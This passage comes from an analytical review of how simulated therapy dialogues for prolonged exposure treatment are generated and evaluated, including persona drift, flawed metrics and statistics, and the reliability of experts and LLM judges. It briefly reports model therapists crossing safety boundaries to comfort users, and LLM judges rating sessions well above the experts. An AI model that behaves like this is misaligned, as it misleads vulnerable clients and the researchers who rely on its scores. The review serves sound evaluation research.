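Turns convert only roughly into minutes. In *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), people played patients in text-based therapy, and 20 turns took about 20 minutes. *ChatThero* (2025), a chatbot project for addiction treatment, equates 60 utterances with about 45 minutes, based on role-plays by clinicians. By these estimates, the students' conversations lasted 21 to 28 minutes, whereas a session of 60 to 90 minutes would need 60 to 120 turns.

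The students' decline can't continue at the same rate for that long, because at 2.39 points per checkpoint the uncorrected score would reach zero after about 13 more turns. The decline must level off, but the study ends too soon to show where. A PE client might also drift more slowly than the students, because the therapist keeps bringing her back to the memory, whereas the friend didn't restate the student's symptoms. Leins and colleagues suggest that conversations organised around a task may restore relevant cues.

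The findings most likely to carry over are that drift starts early and that reminders work only briefly. The score is harder to transfer because a student's ADHD shouldn't fade during a chat, while a PE client's distress is supposed to change. If a simulated client grows calmer by the third retelling, a rater can't easily tell whether the exposure is working or the model is slipping out of character.

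Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *When Clients Stop Following*, where simulated counselling clients often went from resistance to compliance within a few turns, giving an illusion of therapeutic progress. Researchers could estimate how much of the change is drift by having the same simulated client talk about the weather for 40 minutes, then asking her to retell the trauma once. If she is as calm as she is after several exposures, the simulated therapy probably caused little of the change.

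A simulated client can also drift while still answering questions about herself correctly. Luo and Laban measured drift in SPASM by asking the client model the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motives at several points, then comparing the meaning of its answers with those it gave before the conversation. Their relabelling of the history reduced both echoing and drift on this measure. But earlier work cited by Leins and colleagues found that models asked directly about their persona can give stable answers even as the persona fades from their behaviour in conversation. The woman in the car-crash example could confirm at minute 60 that she is terrified of the impact and then describe it calmly.

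#### Does the therapist get worse too?

Leins and colleagues tested only the character, so their figures don't describe a therapist who has to follow a protocol. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and Jiang, 2026) argues that in longer conversations, models gradually cross safety boundaries as they try to comfort people. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that harm in therapy usually accumulates over many turns. Both arguments are plausible for PE, where comfort at the wrong moment is already an error, but neither shows how fast a PE therapist would drift.

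Pombal and colleagues tested 12 models as therapists and found that performance fell considerably on all five of their criteria when conversations went from 20 to 40 turns. The criteria cover general qualities such as clinical competence and the relationship with the patient, not adherence to a manual. The judge also scored each conversation as a whole, so a lower score doesn't prove that the later replies were worse. A therapist with a constant error rate would make twice as many mistakes in 40 turns as in 20, which could also lower the score.

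*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured fidelity with real users. Eighty older adults completed 473 sessions with a voice assistant based on GPT-4o, covering topics such as memory, exercise and social life. The researchers checked whether the assistant delivered the required parts of each session and whether it departed from the protocol. Its main fault was leaving parts out. This matters for PE because a rater looking for bad remarks can miss a therapist's failure to ask for distress ratings. But the sessions averaged only 19 turns and six minutes, so the study provides little evidence about what happens after an hour.

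BN and colleagues have proposed a 20-turn consistency test that would check whether a therapist model's clinical position changes without a reason, whether its risk assessment stays stable and whether its emotional tone remains coherent. Twenty turns would cover perhaps 15 to 20 minutes, less than one full imaginal exposure. Nobody appears to have published a study that plots fidelity to PE against turn number.

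Such a study would need to score each reply in its context and compare early replies with late ones from the same phase. Otherwise, a change in the score might only reflect the move from exposure to processing. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) uses a suitable type of scale for motivational interviewing, a method for helping people resolve mixed feelings about change. A judge gives each reply 0 to 3 points for keeping the session on course, with 1 point for passive drift. A PE scale would have to reward staying with the memory during the retelling and discussing it afterwards.

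### One continuous dialogue or separate segments

Researchers can limit the build-up of errors by generating each phase of a session separately. In *PanicToCalm* (2025), a model wrote counselling sessions for people having panic attacks in three stages, called look, listen and link. It generated each stage in one pass, with a separate plan and goal, and the researchers then joined the stages. *PSY-STEP* (2026) separates finding out about the client's problem from treating it. For PE, this approach would give the model new instructions for each phase, so it would not have to infer whether the exposure had ended.

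It is hard to decide what to pass from one segment to the next. Both projects include the earlier dialogue when they generate a later stage, which keeps the story consistent but also carries early mistakes forward. The dialogues in *Thousand Voices* are separate, so an early interpretation in one can't affect the next, but the therapist in the processing dialogue also can't ask about a detail from the retelling, such as the radio.

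A reasonable compromise could be a short record that lists what the client described, the distress ratings and where they occurred, and any remark the therapist meant to revisit, but leaves out the therapist's own wording. The model may still not use this information. Viranda and colleagues gave their assistant profiles of the participants and summaries of relevant earlier sessions, and its replies strongly reflected the right topic but only modestly reflected the individual participant. A PE therapist who asks about "the accident" in general terms would have the same weakness.

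Another option is to keep one continuous dialogue and have a separate component identify the phase. *Simulating Couple Conflict* (2026) uses a prompt with rules for when a couple's session moves from greeting to complaint, escalation and so on. *DeepSAGE* (2026), a system for a first session of CBT, moves to the next stage when the client's reply meets the current goal or the conversation reaches a turn limit.

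PE would need different rules. A client who produces an insight ten minutes into the retelling hasn't finished the exposure, so a rule that moves on after a satisfying answer could cause the premature processing it should prevent. Imaginal exposure also needs a minimum length more than a maximum. The controller would keep the therapist in the exposure phase for the planned 30 to 45 minutes and repeat that phase's rules before every reply. It would allow processing only after the client had opened her eyes, with an exception for a client who needs to stop.

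## Why standard scores miss these errors

No research team can closely read thousands of generated dialogues, so researchers compare them with real ones using automatic scores. Most of these scores measure who spoke, for how long, how simply and how predictably. The three errors depend on what a therapist should be doing at that point in treatment, and a therapist can make any of them in three or four ordinary words.

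### What the scores compute

*Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts evaluation into four levels. The first level, the surface quality of the text, includes perplexity and readability.

Turn-taking scores count turns, changes of speaker and words per speaker. If two people alternate for six turns, the speaker changes five times, which gives about 0.83 changes per turn.

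Readability formulas estimate how easy a text is to read. BN and colleagues don't name theirs, but their values fit the Flesch Reading Ease scale, on which higher scores mean easier text:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

The formula uses only the lengths of sentences and words. In a transcript of speech, the score also depends on where the transcriber or transcription software put the full stops.

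Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts each word of a text from the words before it. Lower values mean more predictable text. For *N* words it is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to word *i*. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20.

Researchers usually measure coherence by turning each utterance into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculating the cosine of the angle between the vectors of neighbouring utterances. Two utterances on the same subject score close to 1. Text-similarity scores compare a dialogue with a reference text. BLEU counts the short word sequences the two texts share, and BERTScore matches each word with the word closest in meaning in the other text. Both work best when there is a right answer to compare with, as in translation, but a PE therapist could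 usually say several acceptable things next.

### One excerpt, three errors

In this invented excerpt, the woman from the car-crash example is midway through retelling the crash. The therapist asks, "What do you see?" and she answers, "The van. It's coming from the left." He asks, "What's your number?" and she says, "Ninety. My hands are shaking." He asks, "And what happens next?" and she says, "It hits us. The glass breaks."

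Each row below changes one of the therapist's lines and nothing else. The first change is a comment that PE allows, and the other three are errors.

| Change | Original line | New line | Distinct words ÷ all words | Words shared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.90 | 100% |
| Permitted comment | "And what happens next?" | "Stay with the image." | 0.90 | 86% |
| Role drift | "And what happens next?" | "You're hitting the brakes." | 0.90 | 86% |
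| Premature processing | "And what happens next?" | "It wasn't your fault." | 0.86 | 86% |
| Misapplied SUDS rating | "What's your number?" | "You're at ninety." | 0.86 | 90% |

All five versions have six turns, five changes of speaker, 29 words, nine sentences and 34 syllables. They therefore have the same turn-taking scores and the same Flesch score of 104.4 (very simple text can exceed 100). Vocabulary richness, the share of distinct words, falls slightly for two of the errors because the new lines happen to repeat words used elsewhere.

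Role drift and the permitted comment get identical scores, so a simple word-overlap score would penalise a therapist who keeps the client in the memory as much as one who tells her she is braking when she was looking at the radio. The lowest-scoring versions also aren't the worst, since the supplied distress rating has the highest overlap of the four changes.

Perplexity and coherence scores depend on the model that computes them, but one line would barely change either score. Suppose a session has 6,000 words and a perplexity of 14.7. If an error makes four of those words ten times less probable, the perplexity rises only to 14.72. An error such as "It wasn't your fault" might even lower the perplexity, because the phrase is so common.

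A scoring model may well rate the errors as more coherent than the lines they replaced. "You're hitting the brakes" is closer in subject to a van and breaking glass than "And what happens next?", which would fit almost any conversation. "You're at ninety" shares a word with her reply.

Frequent errors would be easier to detect. If the therapist kept interpreting throughout the retelling, his share of the words would rise, and a researcher who measured the exposure separately from the rest of the session might notice. Over a whole session, however, the same rise could come from a longer explanation at the start or a fuller discussion at the end, both of which PE allows.

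### What the 2025 comparison measured

BN and colleagues compared real and synthetic conversations on 21 general measures with the Mann-Whitney test. The test pairs every real conversation with every synthetic one and counts the pairs in which the real one scores higher, with ties counting as half. With *n*₁ real and *n*₂ synthetic conversations, this total, called *U*, lies between 0 and *n*₁ × *n*₂, and it should be close to half the maximum if the two groups don't differ.

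#### How many conversations?

The largest *U* values are 2,500, far below the 40,000 possible with the 200 real and 200 synthetic conversations that the paper describes. The result for the "normalised" number of turns also suggests that the product of the group sizes, *n*₁ × *n*₂, was 2,500. This measure has a mean of 1.00 and no spread in either group, apparently because the researchers divided the number of turns by itself. Every pair is then a tie, so *U* is exactly half of *n*₁ × *n*₂, and the paper reports it as 1,250.

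The published *p*-values best fit two groups of 50. Groups of that size should give a *p*-value of about 0.27 for readability (*U* = 1,090) and about 0.37 for coherence (*U* = 1,120), and the published values are 0.28 and 0.37. Group sizes of 25 and 100 have the same product (2,500), but they would give about 0.32 for readability.

This is a calculation from the published tables. BN and colleagues may have a simple explanation, such as testing a random quarter of the conversations, but they don't mention one. The paper's official record shows no correction, and the evaluation code they promised to release doesn't appear to be public.

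#### Matches and differences

Dividing each *U* by 2,500 gives the share of pairs in which the real session scored higher. A share near 50% means neither group tends to score higher, while 0% or 100% means the groups don't overlap.

| Measure | Real mean | Synthetic mean | Pairs in which the real session scored higher | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker switches per turn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 98% | < 0.001 |
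| Readability | 88.1 | 89.2 | 44% | 0.28 |
| Words per utterance | 68.7 | 22.9 | 100% | < 0.001 |
| Spread of utterance length | 135.9 | 18.5 | 100% | < 0.001 |
| Vocabulary richness | 0.13 | 0.18 | 3% | < 0.001 |
| Perplexity | 14.7 | 21.2 | 0% | < 0.001 |

BN and colleagues present the speaker switches as evidence that the synthetic dialogues preserve the structure of real conversation. But they had merged consecutive turns by the same speaker in the real transcripts, so the speakers had to alternate. The ratio of switches to turns is 0.98 in any dialogue of 50 alternating turns and 0.99 in any dialogue of 100, whatever the speakers talk about. The small gap between real and synthetic sessions is statistically significant because nearly every real session had a slightly higher ratio than nearly every synthetic one.

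They also conclude that real and synthetic sessions had similar numbers of exchanges, based on the normalised number of turns. That measure can't support the conclusion because it equals 1 for every conversation.

The scores did find large differences, mainly in length. Based on the published averages, therapist turns had about 44 words in the real dialogues and 10 in the synthetic ones, while client turns had about 94 and 37. BN and colleagues say they shortened the utterances because of limits on how much text a model can handle. A simpler explanation for the therapist's short turns is that their prompts asked for replies that were "concise, and very short".

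A developer who tried to close this gap by asking for longer therapist replies could easily make the therapy worse, because the therapist should hardly speak during imaginal exposure. The average for real sessions also includes the homework review, the explanations and the processing, when therapists have good reason to say more.

The synthetic dialogue had higher perplexity, which means the scoring model predicted its words less well than those of the real dialogue. BN and colleagues instead interpret this result, together with lower "flow entropy", as a sign that the synthetic dialogue is structured and predictable. Repetition by real clients is one likely reason for the perplexity gap. In the paper's example, a real client keeps saying "freaked out", which is easy to predict, while the synthetic dialogue uses "felt anxious", then "was overcome with fear", then "grew very distressed". Repetition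 also lowers vocabulary richness, but that score normally falls as a text gets longer, so session length could explain part of the difference in richness.

Average coherence didn't differ significantly between the real and simulated sessions (*p* = 0.37), but its spread did, and the real sessions had the larger spread in every pair. A developer who looked only at the averages would have missed this difference. People in real therapy seem to follow the conversation closely at some moments and jump to something else at others.

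BN and colleagues also trained a simple model to tell real conversations from synthetic ones and reported how much each measure contributed. The average and spread of utterance length, together with the two speakers' word counts, made up 58% of the total, while speaker switches contributed 1.9%. They write that turn-taking features were the most influential, but their table contradicts this. A high contribution would in any case point to a flaw in the imitation, because a feature helps to separate real from synthetic dialogues only if the two differ on it.

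None of these differences identifies an error. BN and colleagues say that quantitative measures typically miss the lapses in their annotated examples. This is very plausible given how the scores work, but they didn't test it by comparing the scores of dialogues with and without errors. An easy test would be to insert known errors into a few hundred transcripts, as in the excerpt's table, and recalculate every score.

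### The tests designed for PE

The paper also has a second set of measures for features of PE. Besides SUDS Progression, they include Emotional Habituation, which BN and colleagues define as the drop in distress from the start to the end of the imaginal exposure. The others cover, for example, the coherence of the trauma story and how the therapist handles avoidance.

| Measure | *U* | Pairs in which the real session scored higher | Published *p* |
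|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance Reduction | 2,480 | 99% | < 0.001 |
| Emotional Engagement | 2,450 | 98% | < 0.001 |
| Emotion Intensity | 2,390 | 96% | < 0.001 |
| Trauma Narrative Coherence | 2,310 | 92% | < 0.001 |
| Exposure Guidance | 2,210 | 88% | < 0.001 |
| Cognitive Restructuring | 2,120 | 85% | < 0.001 |
| Avoidance Handling | 1,980 | 79% | < 0.001 |
| SUDS Progression | 1,500 | 60% | 0.073 |
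| Emotional Habituation | 1,350 | 54% | 0.102 |
| Narrative Development | 1,210 | 48% | 0.251 |

The percentages assume the same group sizes and counting method as the general measures. On that assumption, the real sessions scored higher on all seven measures, often by a wide margin, and the *p*-values were small.

In the preprint, BN and colleagues interpreted these results backwards. They described the seven measures as showing "strong alignment with real data (p < 0.001)", and took the larger *p*-values for SUDS Progression and Emotional Habituation as signs that the model might not reproduce the decline in distress. A small *p*-value means that a difference this large would be very unlikely if the two groups were alike. The synthetic sessions therefore differ most clearly from the real ones on those seven measures.

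The published version corrects the first mistake by describing the seven measures as significantly different. It reverses the second, saying that the lack of a significant difference in SUDS Progression and Emotional Habituation "shows promise" and suggests that the model is beginning to capture the decline in distress. One version treats these two results as a weakness and the other treats them as a strength, but they support neither interpretation.

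#### What a large *p*-value leaves open

A *p*-value of 0.073 is not convincing evidence of a difference. There may be no difference, or the groups may have been too small to reveal one. For SUDS Progression, the real session had the larger value in 60% of pairs. With 50 conversations in each group, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the true share could reasonably be anywhere from 49%, which would mean practically no difference, to 71%, which would mean a substantial one.

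To show that the groups are alike, researchers would need an equivalence test. They would first set a range within which differences are too small to matter, such as a share between 45% and 55%, and then show that the whole margin of error lies inside it. Groups of 50 are too small for this, because even an observed share of exactly 50% would have a margin of error from about 39% to 61%.

The *p*-values themselves are also doubtful. Readability's *U* was 160 away from the midpoint of 1,250, with a *p*-value of 0.28. Narrative Development's was only 40 away, yet its *p*-value is slightly smaller. If the groups were the same size, the result closer to the midpoint should have the larger *p*-value, unless many conversations had tied scores. Without ties, groups of 50 would give these values:

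| Measure | Published *p* | *p* recalculated from *U* |
|---|---|---|
| SUDS Progression | 0.073 | 0.085 |
| Emotional Habituation | 0.102 | 0.49 |
| Narrative Development | 0.251 | 0.78 |

The SUDS figure is close, but the other two are far off. Ties could explain this, but so could missing data. If a client never gives a rating, a change in distress can't be measured, and many of the synthetic dialogues may contain no ratings. The paper doesn't describe how such cases were handled.

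#### What the measures leave out

These measures would miss the three errors even with better statistics. Cognitive Restructuring records the client's efforts to challenge unhelpful beliefs, but its definition doesn't mention when she makes them. A session in which she challenges a belief while the van is approaching could score as well as one in which she waits until her eyes are open. SUDS Progression measures the change in ratings, which is the same whether the client chose the numbers or the therapist supplied them. Trauma Narrative Coherence comes closest to capturing role drift because it concerns the client's story, but a therapist who filled the gaps for her might make the story more coherent.

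Exposure Guidance and Avoidance Handling sound more promising because they concern the therapist's conduct. BN and colleagues define each in a single phrase and say only that they derived them from "linguistic analysis, semantic modeling, and interaction patterns". They give no formula, so readers cannot tell what a low score means or whether a comment such as "It wasn't your fault" would lower it.

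In their 2026 paper on safety training, BN and colleagues describe these results more strongly than the data support. They write that the earlier comparison found significant differences in "the frequency and timing of distress monitoring", but the 2025 tables contain no test of how often or when therapists asked for ratings. The only measure that uses the ratings directly is SUDS Progression, and the difference on it wasn't significant.

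### A benchmark marked against Claude

In the *Thousand Voices* benchmark, each model reads a client's six therapy dialogues and rates their emotional intensity from 1 to 10. BN and colleagues use three measures to compare these ratings with reference ratings from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pearson correlation shows whether the two sets rise and fall together. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) gives the typical gap in points. Dynamic time warping (DTW) measures the distance between the two sequences after stretching parts of them to line up.

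Of the eight models, Mistral Large agreed most closely with Claude, with an average correlation of 0.80 and an RMSE of 1.07 points. Mistral Small agreed least, at 0.61 and 1.70 points. BN and colleagues think Mistral Small did badly partly because it had trouble following the required answer format.

Claude wrote both the dialogues and the reference ratings, so the same assumptions about how a session should feel may have shaped both. If Claude wrote a terrified client unconvincingly but rated her emotional intensity at 9, a model that rated her at 5 because of the poor writing would score lower. BN and colleagues say the reference ratings are valid because they agree with human evaluations, but the paper reports no human ratings of emotional intensity. The therapists who reviewed two of the transcripts judged other things, such as detail and patient engagement.

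A program might also score quite well without reading the transcripts, by giving every client the ratings 5, 9, 9, 7, 6 and 4, since the dialogues all follow the same planned arc. BN and colleagues don't report such a baseline, so it is hard to say how impressive a correlation of 0.80 is.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) is a strange choice for a treatment in which timing matters. Suppose Claude rates a client's six dialogues at 4, 9, 9, 7, 6 and 4, and another model rates them at 4, 4, 9, 7, 6 and 4. The second dialogue is the imaginal exposure itself, so the models disagree sharply about how distressed the client was while reliving the trauma. DTW matches the other model's two opening 4s to Claude's first rating and its single 9 to both of Claude's 9s, so the distance is zero. The other measures reflect the disagreement, with an RMSE of 2.0 and a correlation of 0.56.

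Even with clinicians' ratings as the reference, the benchmark would test whether a model can judge how upset a client is. If a therapist interrupts a very upset client at the wrong moment, the correct distress rating is still 9.

### Emotional arcs in real and synthetic CBT

Automatic scores can reveal subtler differences when researchers choose them for a clinical reason. In *Feel the Difference?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reasoned that emotion should rise and fall during therapy, so they measured its course as well as its average. They collected 76 videos labelled as CBT sessions from sites such as YouTube and Vimeo, and called the transcripts RealCBT. They compared 58 of the transcripts with ten separate samples of 58 synthetic dialogues about the same kinds of problem from the public CACTUS dataset.

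The method uses a dictionary that scores words from −1 to 1 on three scales: valence (how pleasant), arousal (how activated) and dominance (how much in control). The researchers averaged the scores over a ten-word window that moved forward one word at a time, which produced a curve for each dialogue and each speaker. They used the curves to calculate averages, variability, and how quickly a speaker returned to normal after an emotional shift.

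| Measure | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Average arousal, whole dialogue | −0.091 | −0.025 |
| Variability of arousal, whole dialogue | 0.116 | 0.104 |
| Variability of valence, counsellor | 0.147 | 0.129 |
| Recovery rate in valence, client | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The synthetic dialogues were more emotionally activated on average but varied less. In all ten samples, the simulated counsellors were noticeably more even in tone than the real ones, and the simulated clients returned to their usual valence faster than real clients. The faster return is consistent with other simulations, in which compliant clients take comfort easily and move on.

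The largest effect was for the variability of arousal in whole dialogues, at a surprisingly high *r* = 0.84. The average difference in counsellors' arousal was larger (0.115 against 0.100), yet its effect size was only 0.41, so the direction of the finding seems more reliable than its size. The pattern also didn't hold for clients' valence, which varied slightly more in simulated clients than in real ones, though the difference was significant in only one sample.

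#### Comparing the curves

Wang and colleagues also correlated the curves of different sessions. The curves of real and synthetic clients were almost uncorrelated, averaging 0.014 for valence, but so were the curves of different real clients, at 0.015. The researchers take the low correlation between real and synthetic clients as a sign that the models fail to reproduce real emotional movement. But real clients have different problems and conversations, so there is no standard curve for a simulation to match.

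The correlation between synthetic clients is weak, at 0.215, but far higher than between real clients. Synthetic sessions may loosely follow a shared template that real sessions lack, perhaps starting with worry and ending with thanks. This is a more natural reading than that of Wang and colleagues, who interpret the correlation as a lack of internal consistency in the models.

Some of the "real" sessions may also be performances. The search terms included "CBT role play", and the researchers judged the videos' credibility partly from views, likes and information about the channel. The sessions last 16 minutes on average, and 91% of the clients have a positive attitude to them. If actors or trainees played many of the clients, the study compares two kinds of simulation, and the gap between AI-simulated and ordinary therapy could be larger or smaller than the one it measured.

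The dictionary method does not apply directly to the three errors either. It scores words one at a time, so "It wasn't your fault" probably counts as unpleasant because of "fault", although the therapist means it as comfort. It also does not account for the phase of the session.

#### Responding to the other speaker

*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten counselling datasets, some human, some reconstructed and some synthetic, to examine how the speakers affect each other. The synthetic dialogues often reached a plausible outcome but differed in how the person recovered along the way. Their patients and counsellors were also consistently less responsive to each other from turn to turn, whichever model or method produced the dialogue. Changing the generation method narrowed several of the gaps, but responsiveness remained limited.

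This kind of measure is closer to what a supervisor listens for, because it relates each reply to the one before. But a PE therapist's mistake can still be highly responsive. The mistaken reply, "That's a really powerful insight," responds directly to what the client has just said. The better reply, "What's happening now?", ignores her remark about control and takes her back to the road.

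## Why reviewers and model judges miss these errors

Human reviewers and capable language models can miss these three errors, even though they can follow what a transcript means and should notice things that word counts and similarity scores overlook. Warmth and coherence are visible in a single line, but the errors depend on facts outside it. For example, the question that led Emory's soldier to his own conclusion would have been a mistake during the retelling, so a reviewer can't judge it without knowing which phase the session is in.

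To spot role drift, a reviewer also has to track who supplied each detail. The line "You slam on the brakes" is invented if the client hasn't mentioned braking, but she may have mentioned it forty lines earlier. Omissions, such as a distress rating the therapist never requested, are even harder to spot because the reviewer has to know what should have been there.

### Lay readers and specialists

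In their 2025 comparison, BN and colleagues write that such lapses often escape "non-clinical annotators", and that people without clinical expertise tend to overestimate fidelity. They didn't test this, as all their annotators had clinical training or supervision and there was no lay group. The three papers they cite in support are about other kinds of counselling. The claim is plausible, but no published study seems to have given the same PE transcripts to lay readers, general therapists and PE specialists.

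The closest evidence comes from ordinary emotional support. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts, paid online workers and three language models annotate the same 200 text conversations, in which one speaker describes a problem and the other responds. The workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, which came from four rating schemes.

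Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the workers. (The paper's discussion gives the last figure as 0.20, but its table supports 0.33.) Agreement depended heavily on the question, as these results from one of the four schemes show:

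| Did the supporter… | Between experts (median) | Experts and model | Experts and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| encourage elaboration? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| give unsolicited advice? | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| paraphrase to show understanding? | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| validate emotions? | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| dismiss emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Dismissal is harder to spot in a transcript than questions or advice because it can sound like sympathy. In one conversation, experts marked the supporter's reply, "Yea, we all wish things were different," as dismissive because it turned a personal difficulty into something everyone has. Four workers gave it four different labels, including "validating emotions". The model's low agreement on dismissal is the most relevant result for PE, where the mistakes also tend to sound supportive.

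Lay readers may still be reasonable judges of how a remark feels. In one of the datasets, recipients rated the support they received, and on six questions the workers' ratings were closer to the recipients' (median kappa 0.33) than the experts' were (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and workers were both being polite. But even if the workers were right about how the replies felt, their ratings would be little help in spotting errors in PE, because a client may well feel supported by a therapist who interrupts her exposure.

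*Assessing fidelity to family-based treatment* compared an expert's ratings of how closely human therapists followed a treatment manual with ratings by a peer, the therapists themselves and parents. On individual items, the peer agreed with the expert more closely than the therapists or parents did. The parents were taking part in the treatment, so their ratings don't show how well uninvolved lay readers would do. The researchers also suggest that rating short segments, or "thin slices", might save time, but in PE this would remove much of the context that a reviewer needs to recognise a mistimed remark.

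#### Judging one reply at a time

Many evaluations judge only a single reply. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) took 90 questions from a public forum where licensed therapists answer strangers. They paired a therapist's answer to each question with one by ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rated the paired answers without being told that AI had written some of them.

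Both groups rated the models' answers as clearer, more relevant to the question, more encouraging and more respectful, and liked them more overall. The therapists also found them more professionally acceptable, although with so few therapists, most of their results would not survive a strict correction for multiple tests. Yet 76% of the public said they would rather get help from a human therapist, and about 70% of the therapists were extremely unlikely to recommend a model for the kind of advice given in psychotherapy.

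These preferences are compatible. The raters were comparing forum posts, and someone who can't conduct therapy can still write a longer, warmer post that is better than a therapist's hurried one. But the rating scale shows why evaluations like this can't detect the PE errors. "That's a really powerful insight" is clear, encouraging and respectful. Even a PE specialist would have no reason to object to it unless they knew that the client's eyes were closed and the van was still approaching.

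### Therapists as a yardstick

The seven therapists who reviewed *Thousand Voices of Trauma* read two full transcripts, so they had much more context. Three called the client's account somewhat detailed and four very detailed. Four found the client moderately engaged and three extremely engaged. However, three therapists rated the session "not appropriate" and four "somewhat appropriate". They rated its value from "not valuable" to "valuable" and the simulated therapist's skill from novice to competent.

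BN and colleagues write in their abstract that clinical experts "validated the dataset's therapeutic fidelity", which is generous given that nobody in the review rated the sessions above "somewhat appropriate". The pattern fits the idea that detail and emotion are easier to imitate than clinical judgement. But the ratings don't show which lines the therapists objected to, so it is unclear whether any of the seven noticed the three errors.

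Licensed reviewers also aren't necessarily specialists in the treatment they review. In *Mind Companion* (2026), ten therapists or psychiatrists and one psychology graduate student rated how well replies fit acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which teaches people to make room for painful thoughts while acting on their values. Two of the eleven knew nothing about ACT, and five had only basic knowledge. The raters judged the AI system's replies consistent with ACT 90% of the time and a human therapist's 38% of the time. The therapist may have strayed from ACT, but raters with basic knowledge may also find ACT easier to recognise when a reply openly uses its vocabulary.

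#### Three psychiatrists, three standards

More training wouldn't necessarily produce agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. After spending 90 minutes together going over the scales and practising, each scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and likelihood of harm.

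Jafari and colleagues report the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of variation in the scores that reflects real differences between the replies. For a single psychiatrist's ratings, it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the factor. Researchers usually consider values below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies to suicidal messages than about replies concerning ADHD.

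The lowest figure was for boundaries, meaning how clearly the AI acknowledged its limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2. Another gave 170 replies a 4, including 163 that the first had given a 2. Interviews explained the gap. The stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only when the AI explicitly said it was an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one was satisfied if the reply didn't pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help.

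Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreements reflect different clinical philosophies, and that averaging the scores produces a standard nobody holds. That is convincing for questions like how cautious an AI should be, but it applies less to fidelity, because the PE manual already follows one philosophy. Two therapists can disagree about whether interpreting a memory halfway through the retelling helps the client and still agree that PE requires the therapist to wait. But they would have to be rating whether the therapist followed PE, and a scale labelled "appropriateness" doesn't specify that.

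### Fifteen counsellors and four model judges

Experts are scarce and expensive, so researchers increasingly use LLM judges, language models that score transcripts against written criteria. The most detailed comparison of these judges with counselling professionals is *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, the Japanese-language study whose experts found the simulated clients too compliant. In its August 2026 version, Kiuchi and colleagues asked 15 experts and four model judges to rate the same 18 complete sessions.

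In the sessions, from April 2024, the counsellor was GPT-4-turbo with a minimal instruction, GPT-4-turbo with a structured prompt, or Claude 3 Opus with the same structured prompt. The structured prompt took the counsellor through the client's concern, hopes, past attempts, resources and next steps, and required two reflections before each question. Each of the three counsellors held one session with each of six clients, all played by Claude 3 Opus. Each session had ten exchanges after the client's opening message.

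The experts and judges scored overall quality and four aspects of motivational interviewing from 1 to 5. Eight to ten experts scored each session without knowing which counsellor was which, and each judge scored it three times. All four judges were too generous on overall quality and on "softening sustain talk", which concerns how the counsellor responds when a client argues against changing.

| Judge | Above experts: overall quality | Above experts: softening sustain talk | Average gap in either direction, all five scales |
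|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.17 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.37 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.53 | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.93 | 1.50 | 1.21 |

The experts' average for overall quality was about 2.95 on a five-point scale, whereas Gemini's was 4.88. In their written reasons, the model judges often praised a respectful tone, orderly structure and quick movement towards a plan, even where the session had little emotional depth. The experts counted premature advice and shallow reflection as serious faults. A judge with the models' preferences could easily reward a PE therapist for offering an interpretation early.

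#### Repeatable scores can still be wrong

Kiuchi and colleagues also measured how consistent each judge's scores were when it rated the same session again. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for a single run ranged from 0.33 to 0.96. On partnership, or how far the counsellor works with the client as an equal, every judge reached at least 0.90. Yet Gemini gave the structured GPT-4-turbo sessions an average of 4.42 for partnership, compared with 3.20 from the experts, and running it again would mostly have repeated the mistake.

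A judge can score consistently and still have a low ICC, because the ICC depends on differences between sessions. For example, Gemini gave every session by the Claude counsellor a 5 for overall quality on every run. A judge that gives almost everything full marks records hardly any such differences.

The experts often disagreed with one another. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of the scales and only 0.03 for softening sustain talk (the client's arguments against change). Averaging over the panel raised the ICC to about 0.8 on the four scales but only to 0.30 for softening sustain talk. The simulated clients rarely argued against change, so the counsellors had few chances to show this skill. Prolonged exposure (PE) has the same problem when a scripted client never avoids the memory, because a reviewer may then credit the therapist for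 handling avoidance that didn't occur.

Random disagreement among the experts can't explain why all four judges scored more than a point higher, since random errors tend to cancel out in an average. But the experts may have been strict as a group. Formal training in the coding manual behind four of the scales takes about 40 hours, and Kiuchi and colleagues didn't calibrate their experts to a common standard. The study also covers one session for each pairing of counsellor and client, and the models that generated the sessions were more than two years old by the time the judges scored the transcripts. It shows that judges and counsellors can value different things in a session, but the gap may be a different size in PE.

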